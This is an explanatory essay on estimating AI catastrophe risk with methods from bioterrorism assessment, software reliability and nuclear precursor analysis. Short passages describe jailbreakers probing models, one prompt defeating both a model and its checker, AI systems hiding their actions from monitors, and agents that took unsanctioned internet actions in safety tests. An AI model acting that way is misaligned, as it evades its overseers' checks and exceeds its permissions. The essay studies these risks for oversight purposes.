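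An attacker can wait for a day when the alarm is out of order, unlike a gauge that sticks by chance. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in January 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Its event tree ran from the terrorists' decision to attack to the casualties, and experts supplied the probability of each choice along the way, including the choice of target and pathogen.

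DHS asked for an independent review, which the National Research Council published as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The review reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the review committee, explains that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to an earthquake or a reactor fault, even though terrorists pick whichever target and weapon best serve their goals.

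Parnell and colleagues use the September 11, 2001 attacks as an analogy. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

This analogy is weaker than it seems, because the low rates mislead only someone who judges each combination of target and weapon alone. If terrorists attack once in ten years and have 100 equally likely combinations, each has a rate of only 1 in 1,000 a year, but the rates still add up to one attack in ten years.

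The objection is much stronger when the defender acts on the assessment. Suppose terrorists would use pathogen A in 80% of attacks, with a 50% chance of success, and pathogen B in 20%, with a 40% chance. Overall, 48% of attacks succeed. A vaccine then cuts the success rate for A to 5%. If the terrorists' choice of pathogen is assumed to stay the same, the overall success rate falls to 12%, so the vaccine seems to remove three-quarters of the risk. If they switch entirely to B, the rate falls only to 40%.

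Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that expert probabilities can be a poor guide to what attackers will do, even if the experts are unbiased and well calibrated. Attackers can investigate their options before they act, so they may know things that the defender's experts do not. For example, an expert might correctly give each of ten routes into a system an independent 10% chance of being open, but an attacker who can check all ten before choosing will find an open one 65% of the time. People who try to trick AI models into giving forbidden answers are often in this position, because they can test prompts with almost no effort.

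DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the changes in the 2008 edition would not have altered the committee's view.

There are reasonable replies to the critics. A government with a limited budget has to weigh bioterrorism against floods and epidemics, which is hard without some estimate of how often attacks will happen. Analysts can make their probabilities depend on the defences by asking experts what terrorists would do once a vaccine existed. Models of the attacker's choice also rely on guesses about what attackers want and know. These replies justify using probabilities of attack, but they do not justify keeping the same probabilities after the defences change.

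Attackers can also defeat several protection layers at once. In industrial plants, the control system and the safety system are often physically separate but exchange data. Tantawy and colleagues show that an attacker who takes over the control system may be able to reach the safety system through this link. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into the control system and a 1% chance of breaking into the safety system directly. Without the link, both fail in 0.1% of attacks. If an attacker who controls the first system has a 50% chance of crossing to the second, both fail in about 5% of attacks, fifty times as often. A developer that uses one language model to answer questions and a similar one to check the answers may face the same problem, since a prompt that defeats the first could also defeat the second.

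### Counting actors and attempts

One way to retain a yearly rate is to divide it into parts that analysts can estimate separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, all from SaferAI, do this with four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

The product of the first two factors is the rate of the initiating event, an attempted attack. Analysts estimate each factor for a world with little or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI changes that factor. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year and 1% succeed, which gives one success a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success, there will be eight successes a year, but analysts who measured only the improvement in attackers' skill would have predicted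 two.

Using averages here can produce badly wrong estimates, because the most active attackers may also be the most capable. Suppose 99 amateurs each try once a year with a 0.1% chance of success, while one professional group tries 100 times a year with a 20% chance per attempt. The expected total is about 20 successes a year, but multiplying the number of actors by the average number of attempts per actor and the average chance of success across actors gives 0.6. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by building separate scenarios for different combinations of attacker, target and method.

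Since the result is a yearly figure, a regulator can compare it with a tolerable frequency or with other risks. The split also shows where a measure would help, because arrests reduce the number of actors, account bans reduce attempts, and better refusals reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. But the factors affect each other, so an estimate made before a new safeguard may not hold after it. For example, attackers who fail more often may give up or try harder.

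### Assuming that the attack will happen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers sabotage in its security rules instead of its safety goals. These rules specify a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand. The attackers include a trained and armed group that may have help from an insider. The operator must show that the plant's defences would stop such a group, but does not have to estimate how often one will arrive. Mock attackers test the guards in exercises.

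An AI developer could describe a team with a certain budget, a level of biological training and a month to get round a model's safeguards, then require that the team's chance of success be at most, say, 1 in 100. The developer could hire testers to act as the team. This approach suits decisions about whether safeguards are good enough for release, or how well a company must protect its model weights. It would also give the developer a measurable standard, which current safety frameworks lack.

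An estimate of the chance that a specified attack would succeed can't show that a yearly limit on harm has been met unless someone also sets an upper limit on the rate of attack. If that chance is 1 in 100, a tolerable frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year allows one such attack per century. Choosing which threat to defend against also involves an unstated judgement about likelihood. Power stations, for example, aren't designed to withstand an invading army. If the threat description understates what attackers can do, the developer may pass every test and still be unprepared for the attackers who matter most.

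### Modelling the attacker's choice

The remaining approach uses a model to calculate the attacker's best action, so experts do not have to supply its probability. Parnell and colleagues describe three versions. The simplest is a decision model in which the attacker and defender make choices and chance determines matters such as whether a pathogen spreads. In another, the defender invests in visible protection, the attacker responds to it, and the defender then reacts to the attack with whatever that investment provided. A game-theoretic version varies the consequences at random to capture the range of outcomes.

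This can reverse a decision about where to spend money. In the vaccine example, suppose the government could instead buy a treatment that lowers the success rate for both pathogens to 30%. With fixed probabilities, the vaccine looks far better because attacks would succeed only 12% of the time. If the attackers can switch pathogens, the treatment is better because they would succeed 40% of the time despite the vaccine. A developer that strengthens its own model's safeguards faces the same problem if attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model.

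A model of attackers' choices helps a government decide which defences to buy, or a developer decide which weakness to fix next. It does not by itself give a yearly rate, because it predicts what an attacker would do but not how many attackers there are. It may also overestimate their skill, since real groups have habits and make mistakes. A developer with a yearly limit to meet would still need to count actors and attempts, and could use the model to revise that count after adding each safeguard.

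## What an absence of failures can show

Once analysts have defined an initiating event, they can count how often it has occurred, but for the worst AI catastrophes the count so far is zero. That is still evidence against a high failure rate, because a system that failed often would probably have failed by now. The strength of this evidence depends on the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred.

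### The rule of three

If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in an exposure T is e^(−λT). The analyst finds the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T.

The 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of years without a failure, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Three failure-free years therefore rule out only rates above about 1 a year. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 failure-free system-years, such as 300 independent systems running for ten years. If an AI scenario's share of the tolerable frequency is 1 in 10 million a year, the developer would need about 30 million system-years.

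Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the 95% means the chance of a record with no failures would be at most 5% if the rate were above the bound. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

A system whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the claimed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing such a test by having at least one failure in 3,000 system-years. With one failure on record, the analyst needs about 4,700 system-years in total to make the same claim, and the earlier years count only if the system is left unchanged after the failure.

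### Starting from a belief

To give a probability for the rate itself, the analyst must start with a prior, a distribution that states what she believed before seeing the data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They act roughly like a number of failures and an amount of exposure that the analyst has already seen. After x failures in a further exposure T, the distribution is still a gamma, with parameters a + x and b + T, and its mean is

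mean rate = (a + x) / (b + T).

Analysts with little prior knowledge often use the Jeffreys prior, which for a rate has a = 0.5 and b = 0. With no failures, the posterior mean is 0.5 / T, the rate that half a failure in T would give. The table applies this prior and three others to the same record of 1,000 failure-free system-years. The optimist's and pessimist's priors are illustrative.

| Prior | a | b (system-years) | Mean rate per year after the test | 95% upper limit per year |
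|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |
| Flat (all rates equally likely) | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Optimist | 1 | 9,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Pessimist | 2 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0047 |

The pessimist's mean is about 20 times the optimist's, although both have seen the same test. If the record were instead 50 failures in 100,000 system-years, all four means would be within about 11% of each other. The prior matters most when there are no failures, so the optimist needs a good reason, such as records from similar systems, for acting as if she had already seen 9,000 clean system-years.

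### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to state only one or two beliefs. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident, before any testing, that a system's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 a year. She wants to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate that her belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After T failure-free system-years,

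confidence = 0.8e^(−0.0001T) / (0.8e^(−0.0001T) + 0.2e^(−0.001T)).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 1,730 system-years, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. She would need about 4,810 system-years if she had started only 20% confident, and no testing if she had started 95% confident. A regulator should therefore examine the starting belief as closely as the test record.

Testing also cannot justify a claim below the rate in her starting belief, 1 in 10,000. She never said how likely lower rates were, so a record without failures, however long, gives her no basis for claiming one.

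A prior is conservative only for a particular question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst prior for an upper limit on the failure probability differs from the worst prior for the chance of surviving the next thousand uses. An assessor who reuses the prior from one question for the other may be too optimistic without realising it.

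### When success lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the case where the assessor doubts this. In the paper's baseline case, she is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If she thinks there is any chance that the results are positively correlated, failure-free tests at first raise her confidence but eventually lower it.

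A simplified version with illustrative numbers explains why. The assessor considers three possibilities:

- The system is good and fails once in 100,000 uses (75%).
- The system is bad, fails once in 10,000 uses, and the tests would reveal it (20%).
- The system is bad, but the tests are too easy or the checker misses the failures, so every test looks like a success (5%).

After 40,000 clean tests, the second possibility is nearly ruled out and her confidence in the system has risen to 90%. After 300,000 clean tests, her confidence has fallen to 43%. Even a good system should have failed about three times by then, so the most likely explanation is that the tests cannot detect failures.

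Software simple enough to have no faults is an exception, since perfect software would also produce an endless clean record. Confidence then never falls, but it may stop short of certainty. If an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system is fault-free and assigns a 10% chance to positive correlation, the formula in the paper caps confidence at about 87.5%. Nobody expects a large AI model to be fault-free, so its developer can't rely on this exception.

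In some cases, a few isolated failures justify more confidence than no failures would. They prove that the tests can detect a failure and that one failure does not always lead to another. A developer whose safety tests never find anything should therefore plant some known faults to see whether the tests catch them.

### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing one copy of the software would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure would still give a very poor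 estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers had hoped to avoid this wait with reliability growth models, which use the improvement from past bug fixes to predict the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli at NASA tried this on data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

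Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. With the flat prior, a program that has run for T hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another T hours. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on those beliefs. To support a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the engineer essentially has to believe in that figure before the test begins.

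Their data on a command and control system also show diminishing returns from debugging. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but mean time to failure increased less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults can cause failures extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one.

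Neither paper rules out very reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a new product will do as well. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely so heavily on one program. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which an analyst could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

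Butler and Finelli found a partial solution for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The method does not help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, but it might help with some AI misuse. Suppose 100 attack campaigns a year reach a model. If testers ran 30,000 realistic, independent campaigns and none succeeded, the upper bound would be 1 success in 10,000 campaigns, or 0.01 successes a year. The main difficulties would be making the test campaigns realistic and checking the answers. Butler and Finelli warn that checking often takes longer than running the test.

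Another response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new type of aircraft may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but only about 1,000 before certification. At that stage the regulator needs enough confidence for, say, the first six months of a small fleet, rather than for the whole lifetime. Experience from those months then supports a claim about a larger fleet for the six months after that.

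Staged release works for aircraft partly because an early crash has a limited death toll. Releasing a model to 1,000 users instead of a million also leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. But if one user could start a pandemic with the model's help, the small release does not limit the damage from the first failure.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the AI systems with the best exposure data. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death.

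Zhao and colleagues reworked this with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the 2016 figure. If nobody had died in those miles, the first assessor would now be 99.4% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, while the second would be only 67% confident.

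But the mileage alone does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, while the 275 million mile requirement applies only if there are no deaths. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The comparison also uses a national average that includes rural roads and motorways, whereas analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). If human drivers caused deaths on those roads at half the national rate, the required distance would double.

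The total also doesn't show differences between cities. Through March, Waymo counted 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Even without a death, the Atlanta miles could rule out only death rates above about 50 times the national average. A tighter limit for Atlanta requires assuming that the cars drive about as safely there as elsewhere.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Over the same period, Waymo's cars had 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes instead of 50. Three crashes are consistent with a true average of up to about 7.8, so a cautious estimate is still an 84% reduction, if the human benchmark is right. If deaths fell in proportion to serious injuries, the cars would be far safer than human drivers on these roads, but the published totals do not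 show whether they did.

### Copies of one model

Frontier developers have far more exposure than Waymo if they may count every conversation. But copies of a model share the same learned parameters, so an input that defeats one will probably defeat them all. A million copies running for a year without a catastrophe are therefore weaker evidence than a million independent system-years, which would support a bound of 3 in a million a year.

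Safety tests have the same weakness. Suppose a developer runs 500 forbidden requests 2,000 times each and the model refuses every time. If the million runs were independent, the upper bound on the model's failure rate would be 3 in a million. If the result depends almost entirely on the wording, the developer has effectively run only 500 tests, and the bound is 3 in 500, which is 2,000 times higher.

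The mix of inputs can also change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that the tests must be representative of real use. A billion ordinary conversations are representative of ordinary users, but an attacker searches for the rare input that causes a failure. Once he posts it online, it is no longer rare, so a clean record from before then does not bound the failure rate afterwards.

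### Failures that nobody sees

A clean record shows only that the developer detected no failures. If the developer detects a fraction d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 / (dT). Three clean years rule out rates above 1 a year with perfect detection, but only rates above 10 a year if the developer detects one failure in ten. If d could be zero, the record sets no upper bound.

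People notice fatal car crashes, so d is close to one for them. It may be very low for AI misuse, because a terrorist who gets useful advice won't report it and the attack may come years later. If an AI system hides its actions, its worst failures may also be the hardest to detect. A developer could estimate d by having testers secretly cause harmless failures and measuring what fraction its monitors detect, although this covers only the kinds of failure the testers think of.

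Poor records can mislead even when someone notices the failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor whose log counts its errors but does not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. It finds that apparently cautious ways of using such a log can produce dangerously optimistic claims. A developer that logged only the number of errors by a misuse filter would have this problem, because the count would not show how often the filter had blocked a harmless request, such as a biology student's, and how often it had let through a dangerous one, such as a poisoner's.

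### When the system changes

Frontier developers also replace their models often. If a developer releases a new model every six months and counts only the current model's record, it never has more than half a year of exposure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 6 failures a year. Treating three years of models as a single system lowers the bound to 1 a year, but this assumes the failure rate stayed the same from one model to the next.

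Statisticians have looked for ways to give partial weight to evidence from before a change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown rates, one before the change and one after. The assessor states how confident she is that the new rate is no worse, and the method finds the worst combination of rates consistent with that confidence.

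*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Dangerous situations make up 14% of driving scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. She also starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. She wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

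In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises her confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving would add very little, because her 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter would remain.

The car's software stays the same throughout, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A new AI model is a harder case because the method depends on good reasons to think the new system is no worse, and a new model is usually more capable than the last one. If it knows more biology, the assessor should expect it to give attackers more help unless its safeguards have improved too. The old model's failure-free record may then justify almost no confidence in the new one.

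Evidence about a safeguard might stay relevant for longer if the safeguard stays the same while the models change. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar argument for self-driving cars, whose simple emergency systems can remain fixed while the driving software learns. They call it only a first approximation, because new driving software changes the failures the emergency system must handle. Similarly, an AI developer might require a person to approve every order a model places with a DNA supplier, and keep that rule for years. The rule's record would still become less relevant if a later model were better at persuading the person to approve.

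## Using data from similar systems and from near misses

When a system's own record is too short to estimate an event rate from, engineers can use failure data from similar systems or study events that could have become accidents but did not. Either way, the estimate depends on a judgement that the evidence applies to the system being assessed.

### Borrowing a failure rate

Suppose an analyst needs to estimate how often level gauges will stick at a new fuel depot. She first chooses a reference group of systems similar enough for their records to be informative. She turns those records into a prior whose width reflects how much those systems differ, then updates it with the depot's own data.

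In an illustrative case, five older depots have each recorded 500 tank-years. Their gauges stuck 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.17 times per tank-year, which gives a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. A gamma distribution with that mean and spread has the parameters

a = (0.10 / 0.05)² = 4 and b = 0.10 / 0.05² = 40 tank-years.

The older depots' experience therefore counts as much as 4 failures in 40 tank-years at the new depot. If the new depot's gauges stick 6 times in its first 20 tank-years, the updated mean is (4 + 6) / (40 + 20), or about 0.17 failures per tank-year. That is between the older depots' mean of 0.10 and the new depot's own rate of 0.30.

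If the older depots differed twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.10, both parameters would fall to a quarter (a = 1 and b = 10), and the new depot's own record would count for more.

| New depot's record | Mean rate, spread of 0.05 | 95% upper limit | Mean rate, spread of 0.10 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 20 tank-years | 0.167 | 0.26 | 0.233 | 0.39 |
| No failures in 20 tank-years | 0.067 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

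Doubling the prior's spread raises the estimate by 40% if the depot has had six failures and halves it if the depot has had none. A wider prior can therefore be less cautious. An analyst who widens it because the group is a poor guide also gives more weight to a short record without failures, which may be luck.

Ignoring the differences is worse. An analyst who pooled all 2,500 tank-years as if they came from one depot would start with 250 failures. After six more failures in 20 tank-years at the new depot, she would still estimate 0.10 failures per tank-year, although the new depot's gauges have stuck three times as often. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, a review of such methods, stresses that a pooled estimate understates the total uncertainty unless the analyst includes the variation among sources.

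Some of the variation is chance. If each older depot had just 20 tank-years of data, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 even if all the depots were identical. Hierarchical Bayesian models account for this by estimating each depot's rate and the spread of the true rates together. But Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, warn that the results can be sensitive to the assumed shape of the distribution. Data from five depots can't show whether one depot in a hundred is far worse than the rest, so how much the analyst allows for that possibility depends largely on the assumed shape.

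### Four tests of an analogy

A depot can borrow from other depots because they do the same work. AI misuse has no such close relatives, so a developer might turn to cybercrime statistics, laboratory accidents or past terrorist attacks. Such data are a good guide to the extent that they meet four conditions:

- The harm comes about by the same mechanism.
- The exposure is the same, so that a rate per year or per group means the same thing in both settings.
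- People notice and report the events equally often.
- The people involved have the same incentives.

Cybercrime statistics are the closest match in mechanism, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's network exploits much the same weaknesses as one who doesn't. Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) relied on this similarity in nine models of cyberattacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the harm when attackers make little or no use of AI. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

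Some attacks go unreported because a company that pays a ransom has reasons to keep quiet. If victims report one attack in five, the true rate is five times the recorded one. Ransomware figures are also a poor guide to how often someone will try to black out a city, because an extortionist needs victims who can still pay. The exposure is changing too. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing methods for quantifying cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems that attack on their own.

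Records of laboratory accidents can't supply a rate of attack, because laboratory staff have an incentive to prevent the release of a pathogen and an attacker wants to cause one. The records may help estimate how a pathogen spreads after release, since it passes between people by the same mechanism whoever released it. But an attacker could release much more of it in a crowded place, so the spread could still differ from that in past accidents.

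Past terrorist attacks are the closest match on incentives, but most involved guns or bombs, which take less skill than growing a pathogen. The record also omits many foiled plots, because police and intelligence services may keep them secret. The rate of completed attacks already reflects the effect of policing, so an analyst who uses it can't also count policing as a protection layer.

Murray and colleagues note in their general methodology that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their rate. The limit is loose, because by the rule of three, 20 years without an attack would rule out only rates above 0.15 a year. Most of those years would also predate AI models that could help an attacker.

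### Two defensible reference groups

Data that pass some of these tests can still give very different rates, depending on whom the analyst counts. Suppose a developer bans 50 users a year for seeking help with biological weapons and wants to know how many would have gone on to attempt an attack. Suppose also that 2,000 terrorist groups were active over several decades and two of them attempted a biological attack. The rate among all the groups is 1 in 1,000. But if only 20 of the groups had ever shown an interest in biological weapons, and both attempts came from those 20, the rate among interested groups is 1 in 10.

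The developer should expect 0.05 attempts a year from the banned users if they resemble terrorist groups in general, and 5 if they resemble the groups with an interest in biological weapons. The narrower comparison seems better because the users have shown an interest too, but typing a question takes much less commitment than looking for a weapon. The rate from that comparison may also be too high, since historians could easily have missed groups that were briefly interested and gave up.

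Carrying both rates through the calculation is more useful than averaging them, because the average of about 2.5 attempts a year hides the disagreement. If the safeguards are adequate at 5 attempts a year, the choice of reference group does not matter. If they are adequate only at 0.05, the decision to release the model depends on which reference group is used, and the data cannot settle that choice.

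### Counting near misses

A near miss provides evidence from the system itself. Engineers call an event a precursor if it completed part of an accident sequence without causing the final harm. To estimate the accident frequency, they multiply the rate of such events by the conditional probability that the remaining steps would follow.

In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba nuclear plant in South Carolina shorted out during a storm, and one of the reactors lost its outside power. A breaker then failed to close, which kept a running emergency generator from supplying its part of the plant for almost two and a half hours. The core was unharmed. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the chance of core damage in those circumstances was about 2 in 1,000.

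A fault can also be a precursor if nothing else goes wrong while it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a backup generator is broken for 90 days, that the plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, and that the remaining safeguards would then fail 1 time in 1,000. The fault adds

0.03 × (90 / 365) × 0.001 ≈ 0.000007,

or about 7 in a million, to the probability of core damage.

The American programme began in 1979, after a committee reviewing the *Reactor Safety Study* recommended making more use of operating experience. Its first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), screened about 19,400 reports that plants had filed from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors. In 52 of these, the chance of severe core damage was at least 1 in 1,000.

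They combined the probabilities and estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. This was well above the limit of 0.1 per 1,000 that the NRC proposed the same year for large core melts, although severe damage does not always mean a large melt.

About half of the estimate came from one event, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the core. For example, if 500 reactor-years contain one accident, ten precursors that each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an accident, and 100 that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected total is 1.2 accidents, or 2.4 per 1,000 reactor-years. Without the accident, the rate is 0.4 per 1,000. The preface to the 1982 report raises the question of whether anyone could say if an accident of that kind had been likely once in 4 years or once in 100. It suggests that the estimate could be too low by a factor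 of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

Some of the inputs were also judgements. According to *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), the study assumed a 90% chance that operators would fix a failed system if they could easily do so from the control room, and a 50% chance if they had to go to the equipment. Moving a failure from the first category to the second raises the chance that the system stays broken from 10% to 50%.

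### The industry's objection

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied within months that the estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), an NRC memorandum, lists the institute's reasons. According to the institute, the study had used general plant diagrams that did not match the actual equipment, counted some irrelevant failures, and given operators too little credit for improvising. The institute also allowed for repairs and new rules introduced since Three Mile Island, and included operating time up to 1982.

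The last of these changes was a mistake, because the institute added the extra years without adding the precursors that happened in them. If a record covers 400 reactor-years, adding another 200 but none of their precursors cuts the estimated rate by a third, however dangerous those years were. The allowance for repairs is reasonable for predicting future accidents, but not for measuring how dangerous the plants had been.

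After the reviews, the study's contractors lowered their range by less than a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Detailed risk assessments of individual plants averaged about 0.3. Minogue thought the two methods were roughly consistent once he excluded Three Mile Island and two other serious events, assuming that plants had fixed their causes. But excluding every accident whose cause has been fixed makes the rate look reassuring even though the next serious accident may have a cause that has not yet appeared.

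Basin and colleagues worked for the company that had done much of the original study, so their review was less independent than its title suggests. They nevertheless concluded that the figure was only a rough indicator of past performance and that nobody should use it to predict the future. Later experience supports them. Roughly 100 American reactors have run for more than 40 years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. At the rate estimated in 1982, 4,000 reactor-years would have produced between 7 and 18 such accidents. The institute's figure, a thirtieth of that, implies fewer than one. The comparison doesn't settle who was right about the 1970s, because the plants changed after 1979.

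A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was already lower, at about 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years. The follow-up study for those years, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, also found a reduction but could not conclude that every decrease in the underlying failure rates was statistically significant.

Minogue considered the ranking of events the programme's most reliable product and the frequency of core damage its least reliable. Each step closer to the accident depends more on calculation and less on observation. That is probably why the programme survived the dispute over its first estimate. The NRC now classes an event as a precursor if its chance of leading to core damage is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a significant precursor if that chance is at least 1 in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor on its list dates from 2002.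 Each plant has 30 days to comment on a finding before the NRC finalises it.

In 2024, nuclear plants filed 165 event reports and the NRC identified ten precursors, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The NRC found one of the ten through an inspection because the plant had not filed a report on it. Two of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would have hidden this because those two events make up less than 3% of the precursors.

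### The agent incidents of 2026

AI developers now have precursors of their own. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval should be wider if many of the runs repeated the same task.

This figure is closer to an initiating-event rate. Measuring it more precisely would not make it a deployment rate, because the tests ran with safeguards off and internet access on. To estimate harm in deployment, a developer must also know how many real runs resemble the tests, how often the safeguards fail and how often an unsanctioned action leads to serious harm.

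Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a year and 1% of them resemble the tests. If the agents attempt unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of those runs, they make 820 attempts a year. If access controls stop 99 in 100, about eight succeed. If 1 in 10,000 successes leads to a catastrophe, the expected rate is about 0.0008 catastrophes a year. The test results make this rate uncertain by about a factor of three. The 1 in 10,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, because nobody has seen enough of these events to estimate it. Reactor analysts faced the same problem with the last steps of their accident sequences.

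The gap is widest for loss of control. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that no catastrophic case has happened, that researchers have no established way to divide the path to one into measurable steps, and that a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. An analyst who sees an agent exceed its permissions therefore can't say how far along that path it is. She can still rank incidents by how many safeguards remained, which was also the more reliable use of the reactor data.

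Precursor analysis may work better for broken safeguards. Suppose 100 serious misuse campaigns a year reach a model, its filter stops working for ten days, and the other safeguards would let 1 campaign in 1,000 succeed. On average, about 2.7 campaigns would reach the model during the outage, and roughly 0.003 would succeed. The developer can calculate this even if no attacker noticed the outage, as long as it knows the rate of campaigns.

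### Missing denominators and late reports

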